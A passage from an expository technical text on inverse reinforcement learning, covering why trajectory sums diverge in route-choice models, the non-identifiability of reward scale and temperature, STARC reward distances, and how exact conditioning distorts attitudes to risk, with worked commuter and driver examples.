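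Oyama split the trips into ten samples of 2,400 and started every search from −1 for both parameters. The search failed for the ordinary model on all ten samples, although the true values gave a finite total and no simulated traveller had used the same road twice. Oyama then used all the trips at once and tried three starting points. The search succeeded from (−4, 3) but entered the region of infinite totals from (−1, −1) and (−3, 0).

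Oyama solved the problem by limiting trips to 15 moves and removing any move after which the traveller could no longer reach the destination in time. The sum then has finitely many terms, so every guess gives a finite total. Estimates from the limited model were close to the true values in all ten samples, averaging −2.48 for length and 1.98 for capacity. The method worked even from starting points where the ordinary model had no finite total.

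Oyama next used 410 GPS traces of pedestrians from a square mile around Kannai station in Yokohama to see whether people prefer streets with visible greenery. With greenery included, the ordinary model failed from all 41 starting values Oyama tried. The limited model gave −0.266 for every ten metres of street and a further +0.049 if those ten metres were green. By that estimate, 100 metres of green street deterred pedestrians about as much as 82 metres of plain street.

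Oyama then used the limited model's estimates as the starting point for the ordinary one. This two-phase procedure worked, giving −0.318 for length and +0.054 for greenery, which makes 100 green metres equivalent to 83 plain ones. A usable estimate without a length limit therefore existed, and the earlier attempts failed because the search didn't find it. This fits Ziebart and colleagues' statement that the best-fitting rewards give a finite Z if every observed trajectory ends after finitely many steps. The park and market show that this result holds only in a model where some choice of rewards gives every loop a low enough reward.

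The effect of green streets is harder to interpret than to estimate. Oyama recorded greenery only as present or absent. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) uses the same network but measures greenery as the share of vegetation in street photographs. It also allows for pedestrians who respond to what they see on the way instead of planning for it.

The limited model also predicted routes better. Oyama fitted both models, with greenery included, to 80% of the traces and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times. The average log probability of a held-out route was −3.71 with the limit and −3.98 without it, so the limit made a typical route about 31% more probable. But Oyama had set the limits using all the traces, including the held-out ones, so that no real route would exceed them. When Oyama set them from the fitting data alone, the tightest limits excluded an average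 of 22% of held-out routes. A model with those limits gives the excluded routes a probability of zero, so a fair comparison depends on how the observer would choose a limit for people they have not yet seen.

*Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* shows how to avoid the failed search without limiting trips. Tran, Mai and Ha choose the rewards and the values of all places together, and require only that each value be at least what the recursion gives. Because a lower value at the starting place makes the observed trips more probable, the best solution satisfies the recursion exactly, provided every place can be reached from the start. The problem also becomes convex, so a solver can find the best answer without a well-chosen starting point. The method still needs at least one set of rewards with a finite total, and does not fix the model of the park and the market.

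### What each repair assumes about the person

The repairs all make the total finite, but they can disagree about what the person wants. Suppose an observer sees many garden visits, with an average length of 8 steps, and fits the model with a single loop at a temperature of 1. Without any limit, the visitor stays for another step with probability exp(c). An average of 8 steps requires this to be 8/9, so c is log(8/9), or −0.12. Other assumptions give different answers from the same average:

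| Assumption | Inferred reward per step | What it says about the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −0.12 | Considers visits of any length |
| At most 20 steps | −0.06 | Knows that the visit must end by step 20 |
| At most 10 steps | +0.38 | Knows that the visit must end by step 10 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | +0.10 | Cares 10% less about each later step |
| Discount factor 0.5 | +0.98 | Cares half as much about each later step |
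| Penalty for the number of options | +0.58 | Gains nothing from an option that is only average |

The observer might therefore conclude that the visitor dislikes the garden slightly or enjoys it a great deal. Observing more visits could reveal a limit of 10 steps, because visits of exactly 10 steps should then be the most common. But the model with no limit, the model with discounting and the model with a penalty for options all predict the same 1/9 chance of leaving after every step, so no number of visits could distinguish them.

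A *fixed horizon* ends every trajectory by a set step. It suits a garden that closes at six, but, as Gleave and Toyer note, the policy can then differ from one step to the next even in the same state. A very long horizon can also make an infinite total finite without fixing what made it infinite. With two footpaths at −0.8, a temperature of 2 and a horizon of 100 steps, Z is finite, but about 95% of the predicted visits last more than 90 steps, so the model predicts that most visitors wander until time has nearly run out.

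*Discounting* assumes that the person cares less about what comes later. In the maximum causal entropy model, it always gives finite values if each reward and the numbers of states and actions are finite, because it also shrinks the entropy bonus from later steps. It does not make the literal sum of exp(discounted return) finite, although Ziebart and colleagues list discounted rewards among the cases in which this sum, Z, converges. If every step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no trajectory of any length has a return below −10. Infinitely many trajectories then have a weight of at least exp(−10) each, so the sum is infinite. An observer who discounts therefore has to use the step-by-step recursion instead of the simple trajectory formula.

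Whether people discount in this way depends on the setting. Oyama describes earlier work with Hato that used discounting to model drivers' short-sighted route choices in extreme congestion during a disaster, but doubts that travellers discount heavily on ordinary trips.

A *trip-length limit* assumes that the person never considers a route beyond the limit, however pleasant it is. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) extends the idea from the number of moves to budgets of time, energy or bicycle rental. These constraints are often real, and ignoring them can distort the inferred reward. In one example, an electric car can take four routes, and the slowest passes two charging stations. With a large battery, the driver takes that route on 3% of trips. With a small battery, the driver takes it every time because no other route is feasible. An observer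 who didn't know about the battery would infer that the driver prefers long journeys.

A budget also makes the driver's options at a junction depend on how much charge the driver has already used, so the observer has to track the remaining budget as part of the state.

The penalty for options comes from Knies and colleagues, who subtract κ times the logarithm of the number of options at each junction. They introduced it to stop overlapping routes from attracting too much traffic, and found evidence in GPS data of an aversion to junctions with more options. The penalty also relaxes the condition on loops. With κ = 1 and a temperature of 1, staying in the garden can be worth up to 0.69 per step before the total becomes infinite. At these values, the penalty has the same effect as including the uniform baseline.

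Researchers can also avoid summing over routes. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) uses a model that works directly on the whole network, without a list of possible routes. Such a model predicts how much traffic each road carries. As Tran and colleagues explain in their 2026 review, the same traffic can come from several combinations of routes, so an individual traveller's preferences cannot always be inferred from it.

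### Leaving out what people enjoy

Modellers have often kept the total finite by including only things that people dislike. Oyama notes that route-choice studies often included only costs such as time and distance, and added a large penalty for U-turns. Ziebart and colleagues likewise modelled taxi drivers as minimising a cost made up of time, fuel, stress and other factors. They also considered only reasonably good routes, which limited the number of cycles. This is sensible for taxi drivers with a passenger and a destination, because few of them want to drive in loops.

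Allowing only costs is much less sensible for activities that people enjoy while they last, such as a stroll, a game or an evening with friends. Longer ones may be better, and a model that allows only costs cannot express this. Allowing positive rewards does not solve the problem if visits can still have any length. In the model with a single loop and no discounting, an average visit of n steps always gives an inferred reward of log(n/(n + 1)) at a temperature of 1. For an average of 100 steps, this is −0.01. Longer visits to the garden would move the estimate closer to zero, but it would never become positive.

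If people stay longer in one garden than in another, the observer still infers a higher reward for the first. But the observer loses the sign of the reward, which matters to anyone acting on the estimate. For example, an assistant that took −0.01 literally would help visitors leave sooner.

One remedy is to make duration part of the choice. Tran and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 review for models of how people spend a day. The person chooses an activity and how long to do it, and the clock advances by that duration. Because a day has limited hours, a finite list of activities and durations makes the sum over trajectories finite, whether rewards are positive or negative. Tran and colleagues warn that the rewards may still not represent preferences, since someone who seems to like staying at home may have a child to look after or no way to travel. Studies have used IRL to generate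 realistic daily schedules from phone records and travel surveys, but Tran and colleagues find that these studies have not yet established whether the learned rewards can support judgements about people's welfare.

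## Why temperature and reward scale cannot be told apart

Even when every sum is finite, an observer cannot tell from a person's choices how large their rewards are. The commuter who takes the bus on 73% of evenings might have a reward gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, or a gap of 10 and a temperature of 10, which means caring ten times as much but choosing ten times as noisily. The log-odds of taking the bus are the gap divided by the temperature, which is 1 in both cases, so watching more evenings would not show which description is right.

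### Only the ratio affects behaviour

The trajectory formula contains the return only in the form R(τ)/α. If we replace the reward r by kr and the temperature α by kα, for any positive k, every weight stays the same, and so do Z and all the probabilities. In the maximum causal entropy model, multiplying r and α by k multiplies the soft values by k as well, because

kα log Σ exp(kQ/(kα)) = k × α log Σ exp(Q/α)

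The policy depends on Q/α, so multiplying both Q and α by k leaves it unchanged. In the Boltzmann-rational model, multiplying the rewards by k multiplies Q⋆ by k, and dividing β by k keeps the policy the same. Levine remarks that an explicit temperature does not make the model more general, because 1/α "can always be multiplied into the reward".

Adding an opponent doesn't make temperature and reward scale distinguishable. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies two-player zero-sum games in which each player responds noisily to the other's strategy, and points out that a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake.

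The observer can still compare reward gaps. Suppose the commuter sometimes walks home, which takes 60 minutes and has a reward of −6. The log-odds are then 1 for the bus against the tram and 2 for the tram against walking, so the second gap is twice the first whatever temperature the observer assumes. Economists use such ratios to put a price on time. If the fitted reward falls by 0.1 per minute and by 0.5 per euro, an hour is worth 12 euros. It is still worth 12 euros if a higher assumed temperature turns these numbers into 1 and 5. Dividing by the effect of money fixes the unit, but Tran and colleagues note in their 2026 review that the result also requires times and costs to be unrelated to whatever the model leaves out.

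### Even the direction of preference is an assumption

Now let k be −1. A commuter with rewards of −4 for the bus and −3 for the tram, and a temperature of −1, also takes the bus on 73% of evenings. This commuter prefers the tram but tends to pick whichever option they like less. That would be perverse, but the observer cannot rule it out from the choices alone, and does so by assuming that the temperature is positive.

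With several steps, flipping both signs usually changes the Boltzmann-rational model's forecast, because Q⋆ assumes that all later actions are optimal, and the best later actions under the flipped reward are the worst ones under the original. The observer still cannot determine the temperature's sign from behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action some probability is the softmax of some set of action values, and that every set of action values corresponds to some reward. An observer who assumed a negative temperature would therefore find a different reward that fits just as well. This is a simple result related to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about learning rewards and errors together.

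### What the observer can recover at a known temperature

Even if the observer knows that the temperature is 1, several rewards still fit. Skalse and Abate prove that, in both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum causal entropy model, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states, or a combination of the two.

*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

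R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the tram passes through a market square halfway home, each half of the journey has a reward of −2, and there is no discounting. Let Φ be 5 at the square and 0 elsewhere. The first half is now worth 3 and the second −7, so the journey is still worth −4. The commuter gains 5 on reaching the square and loses it on leaving, so Φ does not affect their choice between ways home. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the commuter enjoys arriving at the square. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in economics in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who published a machine-learning version in 2021.

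*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards of the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same:

expected R₁(s, a, s′) = expected R₂(s, a, s′)

Suppose the bus gets stuck in a jam on one evening in five. Rewards of −2.5 on clear evenings and −5 in a jam average −3, and so do rewards of 0 and −15. The commuter in these two models chooses before knowing about the traffic and considers only the average, so the observer cannot tell whether the commuter mildly dislikes jams or dreads them. Earlier work mostly overlooked the second kind of ambiguity because it let the reward depend only on the state and the action.

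Neither ambiguity matters for ranking policies in the same environment. Skalse and Abate also prove that two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive constant. When the temperature is known, rewards that fit the behaviour differ only in the first two ways, so they all rank the policies correctly.

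The ranking may change when the environment changes. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to two evenings in five, the first pair of bus rewards averages −3.5, which is better than the tram's −4, and the second averages −6, which is worse. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the dynamics, however small, can produce such disagreements, up to a complete reversal of the ranking. Their proof covers extreme rewards. For a change from 20% to 21% to make the bus worse than the tram, the observer would have to consider rewards such as +17.25 for a clear road and −84 for a jam, and a smaller change would require even larger ones. A limit on the size of rewards could exclude these values, but what counts as a large reward depends on the temperature.

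Watching the commuter both before and after the roadworks would distinguish between the candidate rewards, since only −2.5 and −5 give averages of −3 and −3.5. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which to watch a demonstrator. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. But more environments do not reveal the scale, because multiplying all the rewards and the temperature by ten fits both sets of evenings equally well.

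### When a wrong temperature is harmless

If the true temperature is α and the observer assumes α′, the observer infers the true reward multiplied by α′/α, apart from the ambiguities above. That factor is positive, so the inferred reward ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove this for both models, even if the temperature depends on the reward in an unknown way. For example, people might choose more carefully when more is at stake overall. The same argument applies because one person with one reward function still has only one temperature.

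The theorem also shows that a wrong temperature is the only mistake about the demonstrator that never changes the ranking of policies in these models. Wrong dynamics, for instance, can change it. But if an observer needs only the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the right answer for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

An experiment by Virk and colleagues illustrates the harmless case, although they present it as a warning. They simulated games with ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and a reward weight vector of Euclidean length 1. From 10,000 observed plays, a method given the true temperature recovered the weights with an average error of 0.14. Assuming a temperature of 1 raised the error to 0.50, and assuming 4 raised it to 1.04. Halving every weight would by itself produce an error of 0.5, and doubling every weight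 would produce an error of 1. Nearly all of the extra error therefore came from scale, and the estimates preserved the relative importance of the features.

Virk and colleagues' own method estimated the temperature along with the weights and had an error of 0.12. It could do this because they gave it the weights' true length, which was 1 by construction. When they gave it a wrong length, from a tenth to ten times the true one, it still found the right direction, but its temperature estimate was wrong by the same factor as the length. Fixing the length is a sensible convention, but nobody knows the correct length for a real person.

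### Distances that ignore scale

The inference got every comparison right despite its error of 1.04. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that ordinary distance is the wrong way to compare rewards. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far away without changing how it ranks policies. Two rewards can also be very close and rank the options in opposite orders, as when one gives 0.001 to the bus and 0 to the tram, and the other gives 0 to the bus and 0.001 to the tram.

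They use *STARC distances* instead, short for "standardised reward comparison". The version they use most works in three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless the length is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the results.

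For the commuter's repeated choice between bus, tram and walking, the first step subtracts the average. The rewards −3, −4 and −6 become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and dividing by their length of 2.16 gives 0.62, 0.15 and −0.77. Starting from −30, −40 and −60 gives the same three numbers, so the distance between the two sets of rewards is 0. Someone with the commuter's rewards for tram and walking swapped would be at a distance of 0.65 from the commuter. Someone with opposite preferences would be at a distance of 1, the maximum.

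Acting on the wrong reward loses little, even in the worst case, if its STARC distance from the right one is small, and could lose a lot if the distance is large. This loss is a share of the difference between the best and the worst policy, so the distance doesn't show how large that difference is or whether it matters.

Scale also affects how much data the observer needs. With a gap of 1 and a temperature of 10, the commuter takes the bus on only 52.5% of evenings. Over 100 evenings, there is about a 27% chance that the commuter takes the tram more often, and the observer would then infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, in any model where behaviour varies smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce an almost completely wrong reward. This happens when the reward is tiny compared with the noise. They suggest excluding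 such rewards by setting a minimum size, which again requires a scale.

### A wrong temperature as a rescaled reward

Villin and colleagues use the equivalence to calculate the cost of a wrong temperature. A demonstrator with inverse temperature β, watched by an observer who assumes β′, behaves exactly like a demonstrator with inverse temperature β′ whose rewards are β/β′ times as large. All their guarantees then apply to the rescaled reward. Returning to the true reward adds a loss of at most

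(β/β′ − 1)² × a constant that depends on the reward and the environment

provided that the rescaled reward is close to the true one. They add that no number of demonstrations removes this loss.

This result is compatible with the theorem that a wrong temperature does no harm, because the two use different measures. Villin and colleagues score a policy by its expected reward plus the entropy bonus at the assumed temperature, so a policy based on a correct ranking can still score lower for being too random or too predictable. Suppose the commuter's true gap is 1 and the observer assumes a temperature of 1. If the commuter is 10% more careful than assumed, the observer infers a gap of 1.1 and the resulting policy scores about 0.001 below the best. If the commuter is 20% more careful, the shortfall is about 0.004. Someone who takes the best action under the inferred reward loses no reward in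 either case.

Villin and colleagues also require the rescaled reward to lie within a fixed limit, because their method searches only among rewards up to that size. If the demonstrator is much more careful than the observer assumes, the reward that explains the behaviour may exceed that limit, so the search would miss it.

### Penalties on large rewards

Many methods discourage large rewards with a penalty or a *prior*, a probability distribution over rewards that represents the observer's beliefs before seeing any behaviour. Both treat r and kr differently, so (r, α) and (kr, kα) are no longer exactly equivalent. A wrong temperature can then change the ranking.

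Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on 620 of 1,000 mornings and a window seat over an aisle seat on 8 of 10 flights. An observer wants to know which preference is stronger and assumes the same temperature for both. The observer gives the reward gap between each pair of options a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the most probable gap given the observed choices.

| Method | Assumed temperature | Tea over coffee | Window over aisle |
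|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 1 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| No prior | 10 | 4.9 | 13.9 |
| Prior | 1 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Prior | 10 | 3.5 | 0.29 |

Without the prior, the preference for a window seat is 2.8 times as strong as the preference for tea at either temperature. With the prior and a temperature of 10, the preference for tea is twelve times as strong as the preference for a window seat. Explaining the choices at that temperature requires large rewards, which the prior makes unlikely, and ten flights provide too little evidence to outweigh it. The observer would put this person on a flight with tea and an aisle seat instead of one with coffee and a window seat, purely because of the assumed temperature. With enough flights the distortion would disappear, since the prior stays fixed while the evidence grows.

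Estimating the temperature from the same data does not determine the reward scale, because halving the rewards and the temperature together leaves the fit unchanged. If a method penalises only the size of the rewards, halving both also reduces the penalty, so the method would shrink both towards zero. A prior on the temperature would stop this, but the scale would then come from that prior and the penalty, not from the data.

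In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) show how researchers handle this in practice. Their method updates a prior over rewards using demonstrations. They set the prior's standard deviation to roughly match the size of the rewards in each task: 50 for a spacecraft-landing game, 1 for a driving simulation and 0.5 for two Atari games. Training then adjusted this value in the first two tasks. They also gave the method the inverse temperature they had used to generate the demonstrations. Researchers would have neither the reward size nor the inverse temperature if the demonstrator were a person.

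In a separate test, Bajgar and colleagues gave the method wrong inverse temperatures. They used four kinds of demonstrator, from random to optimal, tried all four inverse temperatures on each, and repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, the method predicted the best actions most reliably when it assumed the demonstrator was noisier than they were. Overall, they found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was safer than overestimating it. The robustness theorem predicts no such effect, but it concerns an observer with unlimited data and no prior.

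### A demonstrator who never makes a mistake

Suppose the commuter takes the bus on all 100 evenings. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 5 gives this record a probability of 51%, and a gap of 10 gives it a probability of 99.5%. Every increase in the gap improves the fit, so no finite gap fits best. Software that searches for the best gap returns whatever value it has reached when it stops.

The limit makes sense mathematically because, as Levine notes, the exponential model turns into ordinary reward maximisation when the rewards become infinitely large, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. But the inferred size of the reward no longer describes the commuter. With the prior from the previous example, the most probable gap grows from 1.6 after 10 evenings on the bus to 3.4 after 100 and 5.2 after 1,000, even though the commuter's preference stays the same.

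A perfect record also contains less information about the other options. Someone who always takes the bus never shows whether they would rather take the tram or walk. Skalse and Abate prove that different rewards can have the same optimal actions and still rank the policies differently, except when there is a single state with two actions. Occasional mistakes reveal the order of the inferior options, as long as worse mistakes are rarer. Villin and colleagues leave perfect demonstrators out of their framework for this reason. They suggest approximating them with a high inverse temperature, though this weakens the guarantees.

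Most people are perfectly consistent in some choices but not in others. At a single temperature, someone who always locks the front door but takes the bus on 73% of evenings would seem to value the locked door infinitely more than the faster journey.

### Uses that need an absolute size

A ranking of policies is enough if an assistant only maximises the inferred reward, but not if someone combines that reward with a number from another source.

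Suppose an assistant plans the commuter's journeys, and an engineer adds a fixed safety penalty of 5 because the bus route crosses a dangerous junction. If the observer assumed a temperature of 1, the bus is better than the tram by 1 before the penalty and worse by 4 after it, so the assistant recommends the tram. With the same data and the same penalty, an assumed temperature of 10 makes the bus better by 10 before the penalty and by 5 after it, so the assistant recommends the bus.

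The same problem affects whether the assistant asks the commuter a question. Suppose the assistant plans to book the bus but estimates a 20% chance that the commuter would prefer the tram today, by the usual margin. Booking without asking then loses 0.2 times the gap on average, which is 0.2 at a temperature of 1 and 2 at a temperature of 10. If the engineer has set the penalty for an interruption at 0.5, the assistant asks only in the second case. The assistant will therefore ask too often if the observer overestimates the temperature and too rarely if the observer underestimates it.

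One solution is to measure the extra penalty in the same unit as the reward. If the observer also sees how many minutes the commuter will spend to avoid a dangerous junction or an interruption, all the numbers scale together and the temperature cancels. This works well for interruptions, where the commuter's own view is what matters, but less well for safety penalties, which engineers often add because they do not want to rely on people's own choices.

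### Reliable choice as strong preference

When the observer sets the temperature to 1, as many papers do, one unit of reward is the difference between two options that makes the odds of choosing the better one 2.72 to 1. The noise in the person's choices then sets the scale for measuring what they want, so a choice that someone makes more reliably counts as a stronger preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states this assumption for training language models on human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers. It assumes that people choose the better answer more often when the difference in reward is larger, that β controls how consistently they do so, and that any departures from this pattern are uniform random noise.

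A consistent choice doesn't always reflect a strong preference, though the two often go together because people rarely make mistakes about things that matter a great deal and are easy to see. Someone who puts on their left shoe first every morning probably doesn't care much about the order, yet the log-odds of that choice are unbounded. A patient who picks the better of two treatments only 60% of the time, because the leaflets are confusing, may have their life at stake, yet the log-odds are only 0.4.

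In expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, someone who prefers the bus by the slightest margin takes it every time, so the consistency of their choices does not show how strong the preference is. Choices between gambles do. If the commuter is indifferent between a certain tram journey and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the bus and a one-third chance of walking, then the utility gap between tram and walking is twice the gap between bus and tram. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by ten changes none of the commuter's preferences, but in the exponential model at a fixed temperature it raises the share of evenings by bus from 73% to 99.995%.

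For the rewards of −3, −4 and −6, the gambles and the log-odds both give a second gap twice the first. For a real person, the two might give different ratios. An observer with both kinds of evidence could test whether the noise is a reliable unit for measuring reward gaps. Choice frequencies alone show only how large the gaps are relative to the noise.

The unit of reward would still matter if another formula replaced the exponential. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour varies smoothly with reward and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes it, then the model must predict the same behaviour for every reward. This is because shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the behaviour unchanged, so that behaviour must match what the model predicts when all rewards are zero.

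## How reward scale sets the attitude to risk

Under exact conditioning on the optimality variable, multiplying every reward by ten can make someone who slightly avoids a gamble take it most of the time. This can't happen in expected-utility theory.

Suppose a driver has two ways home. A detour always adds ten minutes. A bridge adds nothing on half the evenings and 40 minutes on the other half. If the reward is −1 for every ten minutes of delay, the detour is worth −1 and the bridge is worth 0 or −4, an average of −2. A driver who wants the lowest average delay should take the detour.

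### What the filter does to a gamble

At a temperature of 1, if we start with 5,000 evenings on each route and discard those on which the coin comes up "no", 1,839 evenings remain on the detour. On the bridge, all 2,500 clear evenings remain, because exp(0) is 1, and so do 46 of the 2,500 jammed ones. The bridge therefore accounts for 58% of the remaining evenings, despite its worse average.

The bridge's overall chance of a "yes" is 0.509, and the logarithm of 0.509 is −0.675, so the bridge counts for as much as a certain reward of −0.675. In general, exact conditioning values a gamble with return R at

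α log E[exp(R/α)]

where E is the average over outcomes. The same happens at every step of a longer problem. The chance that all later coins come up "yes" is an average over the possible next states, and the logarithm comes after the averaging, so

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

The maximum causal entropy model replaces the last term with the plain average of V(s′). Levine points out that one very good outcome can dominate the exponential version even if terrible outcomes are likely.

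The bridge's score can never fall below log 0.5, or −0.69, because the clear evenings alone guarantee that much. It would beat the detour's −1 even if the 40-minute jam became a fatal accident. If the bridge were clear on only one evening in a hundred, the limit would fall to −4.6, and a bad enough jam would make the driver choose the detour. But multiplying all the rewards by ten would lower the detour's score to −10 and leave the limit at −4.6, so the driver would prefer the bridge again.

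### Inverse temperature as a taste for variance

An approximation shows how the temperature affects risk. Let μ be the gamble's average, σ² its variance and β = 1/α. Then

E[exp(βR)] = exp(βμ) × E[exp(β(R − μ))] ≈ exp(βμ) × (1 + β²σ²/2)

because the first-order term averages to zero. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] ≈ μ + (β/2)σ²

The inverse temperature therefore sets both how reliably the demonstrator picks the option with the higher score and how much they like variance. O'Donoghue (2023) notes in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* that the formula is exact for normally distributed returns. For any distribution, the score is at least the average return, so exact conditioning can never describe someone who dislikes risk.

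The bridge's variance is 4. With β = 0.1, the approximation gives −1.8, which matches the exact score. With β = 1, it gives 0, well above the exact score of −0.675, because it works only when β is small compared with the spread of outcomes. As β rises, the exact score moves from the average outcome towards the best one, which it never exceeds, so the demonstrators who make the fewest errors also gamble the most recklessly.

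Changing the reward scale at a fixed temperature has the same effect on choices. If we divide all rewards by ten, the detour scores −0.10 and the bridge about −0.18, so the detour wins. The two tie when we multiply the original rewards by 0.61.

### Why the model likes risk, and the repair

Of the 2,546 bridge evenings that passed the filter, 2,500 were clear. The driver in the model therefore crosses a bridge that is clear 98% of the time, while the real one is clear 50% of the time. This control over chance lowers the score, through what Levine describes as a penalty for moving probabilities away from the true ones. The penalty is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Moving the bridge's chance of being clear from 50% to 98% subtracts 0.60, and the few remaining jams subtract another 0.07, for a total score of −0.675.

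Gleave and Toyer describe the penalty as a "log cost" incurred in exchange for good luck. In their example, a shortcut leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 or −100, while a longer path always leads to the reward of 1. With enough discounting, the model favours the shortcut, even though the longer path always has the higher average return.

Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed, so that the bridge's score is its average, −2. This is a form of *variational inference*, which replaces a distribution with the closest one from a restricted set. Here the set contains only the trajectory distributions that a driver could produce in real traffic.

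The maximum causal entropy model leads to the same formula by including only the randomness of actions in its entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of outcomes. At a temperature of 1, a bonus for trajectory entropy would add 0.69 to the bridge's score only because its traffic is unpredictable. Economists did not need this restriction to actions, because the derivation Rawat and Rust give, which starts from private extra rewards, already averages the value of the next state under the true probabilities.

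The table shows how often the driver takes the bridge at a temperature of 1.

| Rewards multiplied by | Exact conditioning | Fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 58% | 27% |
| 3 | 91% | 5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With fixed dynamics, multiplying the rewards by k makes the detour worth −k and the bridge worth −2k on average. The log-odds of taking the detour are k, which is positive at every scale. The scale still affects how consistently the driver takes the detour, but it no longer affects which route they prefer.

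The older formula remains in use because it is easier to compute. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning, which extends IRL to problems too large for exact planning, relies on it and is well founded only when outcomes are certain.

### What an observer infers from a refusal

Suppose the driver takes the detour on 73% of evenings. An observer assumes a temperature of 1 and a reward of −k for every ten minutes of delay, and wants to find k.

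With fixed dynamics, the log-odds of the detour are 1, so k = 1. Under exact conditioning, no value of k fits, because the detour's predicted share peaks at 53%, when k is 0.27. The best estimate is therefore 0.27, and the observer concludes that the driver cares roughly a quarter as much about delay as the fixed-dynamics model implies. Even if the driver refused the bridge every evening, the estimate under exact conditioning would still be 0.27, whereas with fixed dynamics it would grow without limit.

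The result is stranger if the observer estimates the reward of each outcome separately. Even an infinitely bad jam leaves the bridge with half the weight it would have if it were certain to be clear. Under exact conditioning, the observer must therefore conclude that anyone who takes the detour on more than two-thirds of evenings prefers it to a clear bridge. An assistant that used this estimate would send the driver on the detour even when the radio had just reported a clear bridge.

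Fixed dynamics can mislead the observer too, because this model assumes that the driver cares only about averages. Suppose the detour takes 30 minutes, worth −3, and the driver still chooses it on 73% of evenings, although the bridge averages −2. If reward must be proportional to delay, the observer infers that the driver enjoys delays. If the reward of a jam can vary, the observer infers that a 40-minute jam is worth −8 instead of −4. That may be true, since a long delay can make someone miss dinner. But the driver might instead dislike uncertainty, which the model can represent only by changing the rewards.

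### Can gambles reveal the scale?

Although the bridge's appeal depends on the size of the rewards, we cannot infer the reward scale from gambles any more than from other choices, because exact conditioning still depends only on R/α.

Gambles can instead test whether one parameter can account for both the noise in a demonstrator's choices and their attitude to risk. Suppose the driver chooses a certain 10-minute delay over a certain 20-minute delay on 73% of evenings. At a temperature of 1, 10 minutes are then worth one unit of reward. Exact conditioning predicts that this driver will take the bridge on 58% of evenings, and fixed dynamics predicts 27%. If the driver takes it on only 10%, both predictions are wrong.

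A model with two parameters can fit this driver. Let λ describe the attitude to risk and β the consistency of choice:

score of a gamble = (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

probability of an option ∝ exp(β × score)

A demonstrator with a positive λ likes risk, and one with a negative λ dislikes it. As λ approaches zero, the score becomes the average return. For this driver, β is 1 and λ is about −0.82. Both numbers depend on the assumed reward scale, but their ratio λ/β does not, so the observer can learn it from behaviour. Exact conditioning fixes this ratio at 1 and the repaired model fixes it at 0, so neither model estimates it from the driver's choices.

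O'Donoghue deliberately uses one parameter for both purposes. The goal is an algorithm that explores well, and favoring uncertainty makes it try actions whose value is uncertain. The algorithm adjusts the parameter to limit the reward it loses while learning. Favoring uncertainty makes sense when experience can remove it, but the risk of a jam on the bridge stays the same however often the driver crosses.

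### Models that describe risk separately

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) give the softmax its own β and describe the attitude to risk with separate parameters, which they estimate from demonstrations. One of their options for describing this attitude comes from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People typically avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses.

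The reference point can decide which route the driver prefers. Suppose the driver feels gains and losses in proportion to their square roots. If the driver regards a clear bridge as normal, the detour is a loss of √1 = 1 and the bridge averages a loss of √4/2, also 1, so the driver is indifferent. If the driver regards a 40-minute jam as normal, the detour is a gain of √3, or 1.73, and the bridge averages a gain of 1, so the driver prefers the detour. An observer therefore needs to know or estimate what the driver regards as normal.

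Under the exponential form, a slight aversion to moderate risks also implies an absurd aversion to large ones, a problem that Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) take from the economist Matthew Rabin in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. With λ at −0.82, the driver would refuse a 50% chance of losing nine minutes even if the other outcome saved a year. Exact conditioning has the opposite effect, and the driver takes the bridge however large the possible loss.

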